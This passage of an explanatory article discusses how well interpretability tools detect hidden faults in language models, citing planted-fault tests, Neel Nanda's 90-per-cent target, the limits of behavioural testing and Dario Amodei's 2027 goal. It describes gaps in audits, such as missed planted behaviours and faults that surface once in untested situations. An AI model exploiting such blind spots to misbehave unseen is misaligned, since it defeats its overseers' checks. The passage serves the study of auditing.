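| 80% | 2.2% |
| 100% | 0% |

Finding nothing with the weakest tool should hardly change the auditor's belief about whether the model has a fault. A tool's detection rate for natural faults is usually unknown. Researchers can estimate it from planted faults, but the estimate depends heavily on how they planted them.

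Pragmatists accept this limit. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, no longer expected complete reverse engineering when Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025. Wiblin's summary suggests that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time, together with other safety methods, should be enough to muddle through. If the two figures are independent, a given concept would be detected on 81 per cent of occasions. That would be very useful for monitoring a model that misbehaves repeatedly, but much less useful for ruling out a fault that appears once in an untested situation.

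Behavioural tests have the same weakness, since they cover only a sample of what a model might do. Complete understanding would remove this weakness in principle. For small networks that add numbers, researchers have proved limits on part of the error without trying every input, but they have nothing comparable for a commercial language model. An auditor deciding on a release this year can only combine several imperfect checks, preferably ones that fail for different reasons.

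### The target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that researchers could understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful. He set a public target for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Meeting that target requires much less than a complete explanation of the model, so it is compatible with Anthropic's turn towards practical work.

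As of December 2026, the field is closer to the target but has not reached it. In the larger tests on open models, agents with white-box tools still missed a quarter or more of the planted behaviours. Nobody knows how many faults Claude had, so nobody can say whether the methods found most of them.
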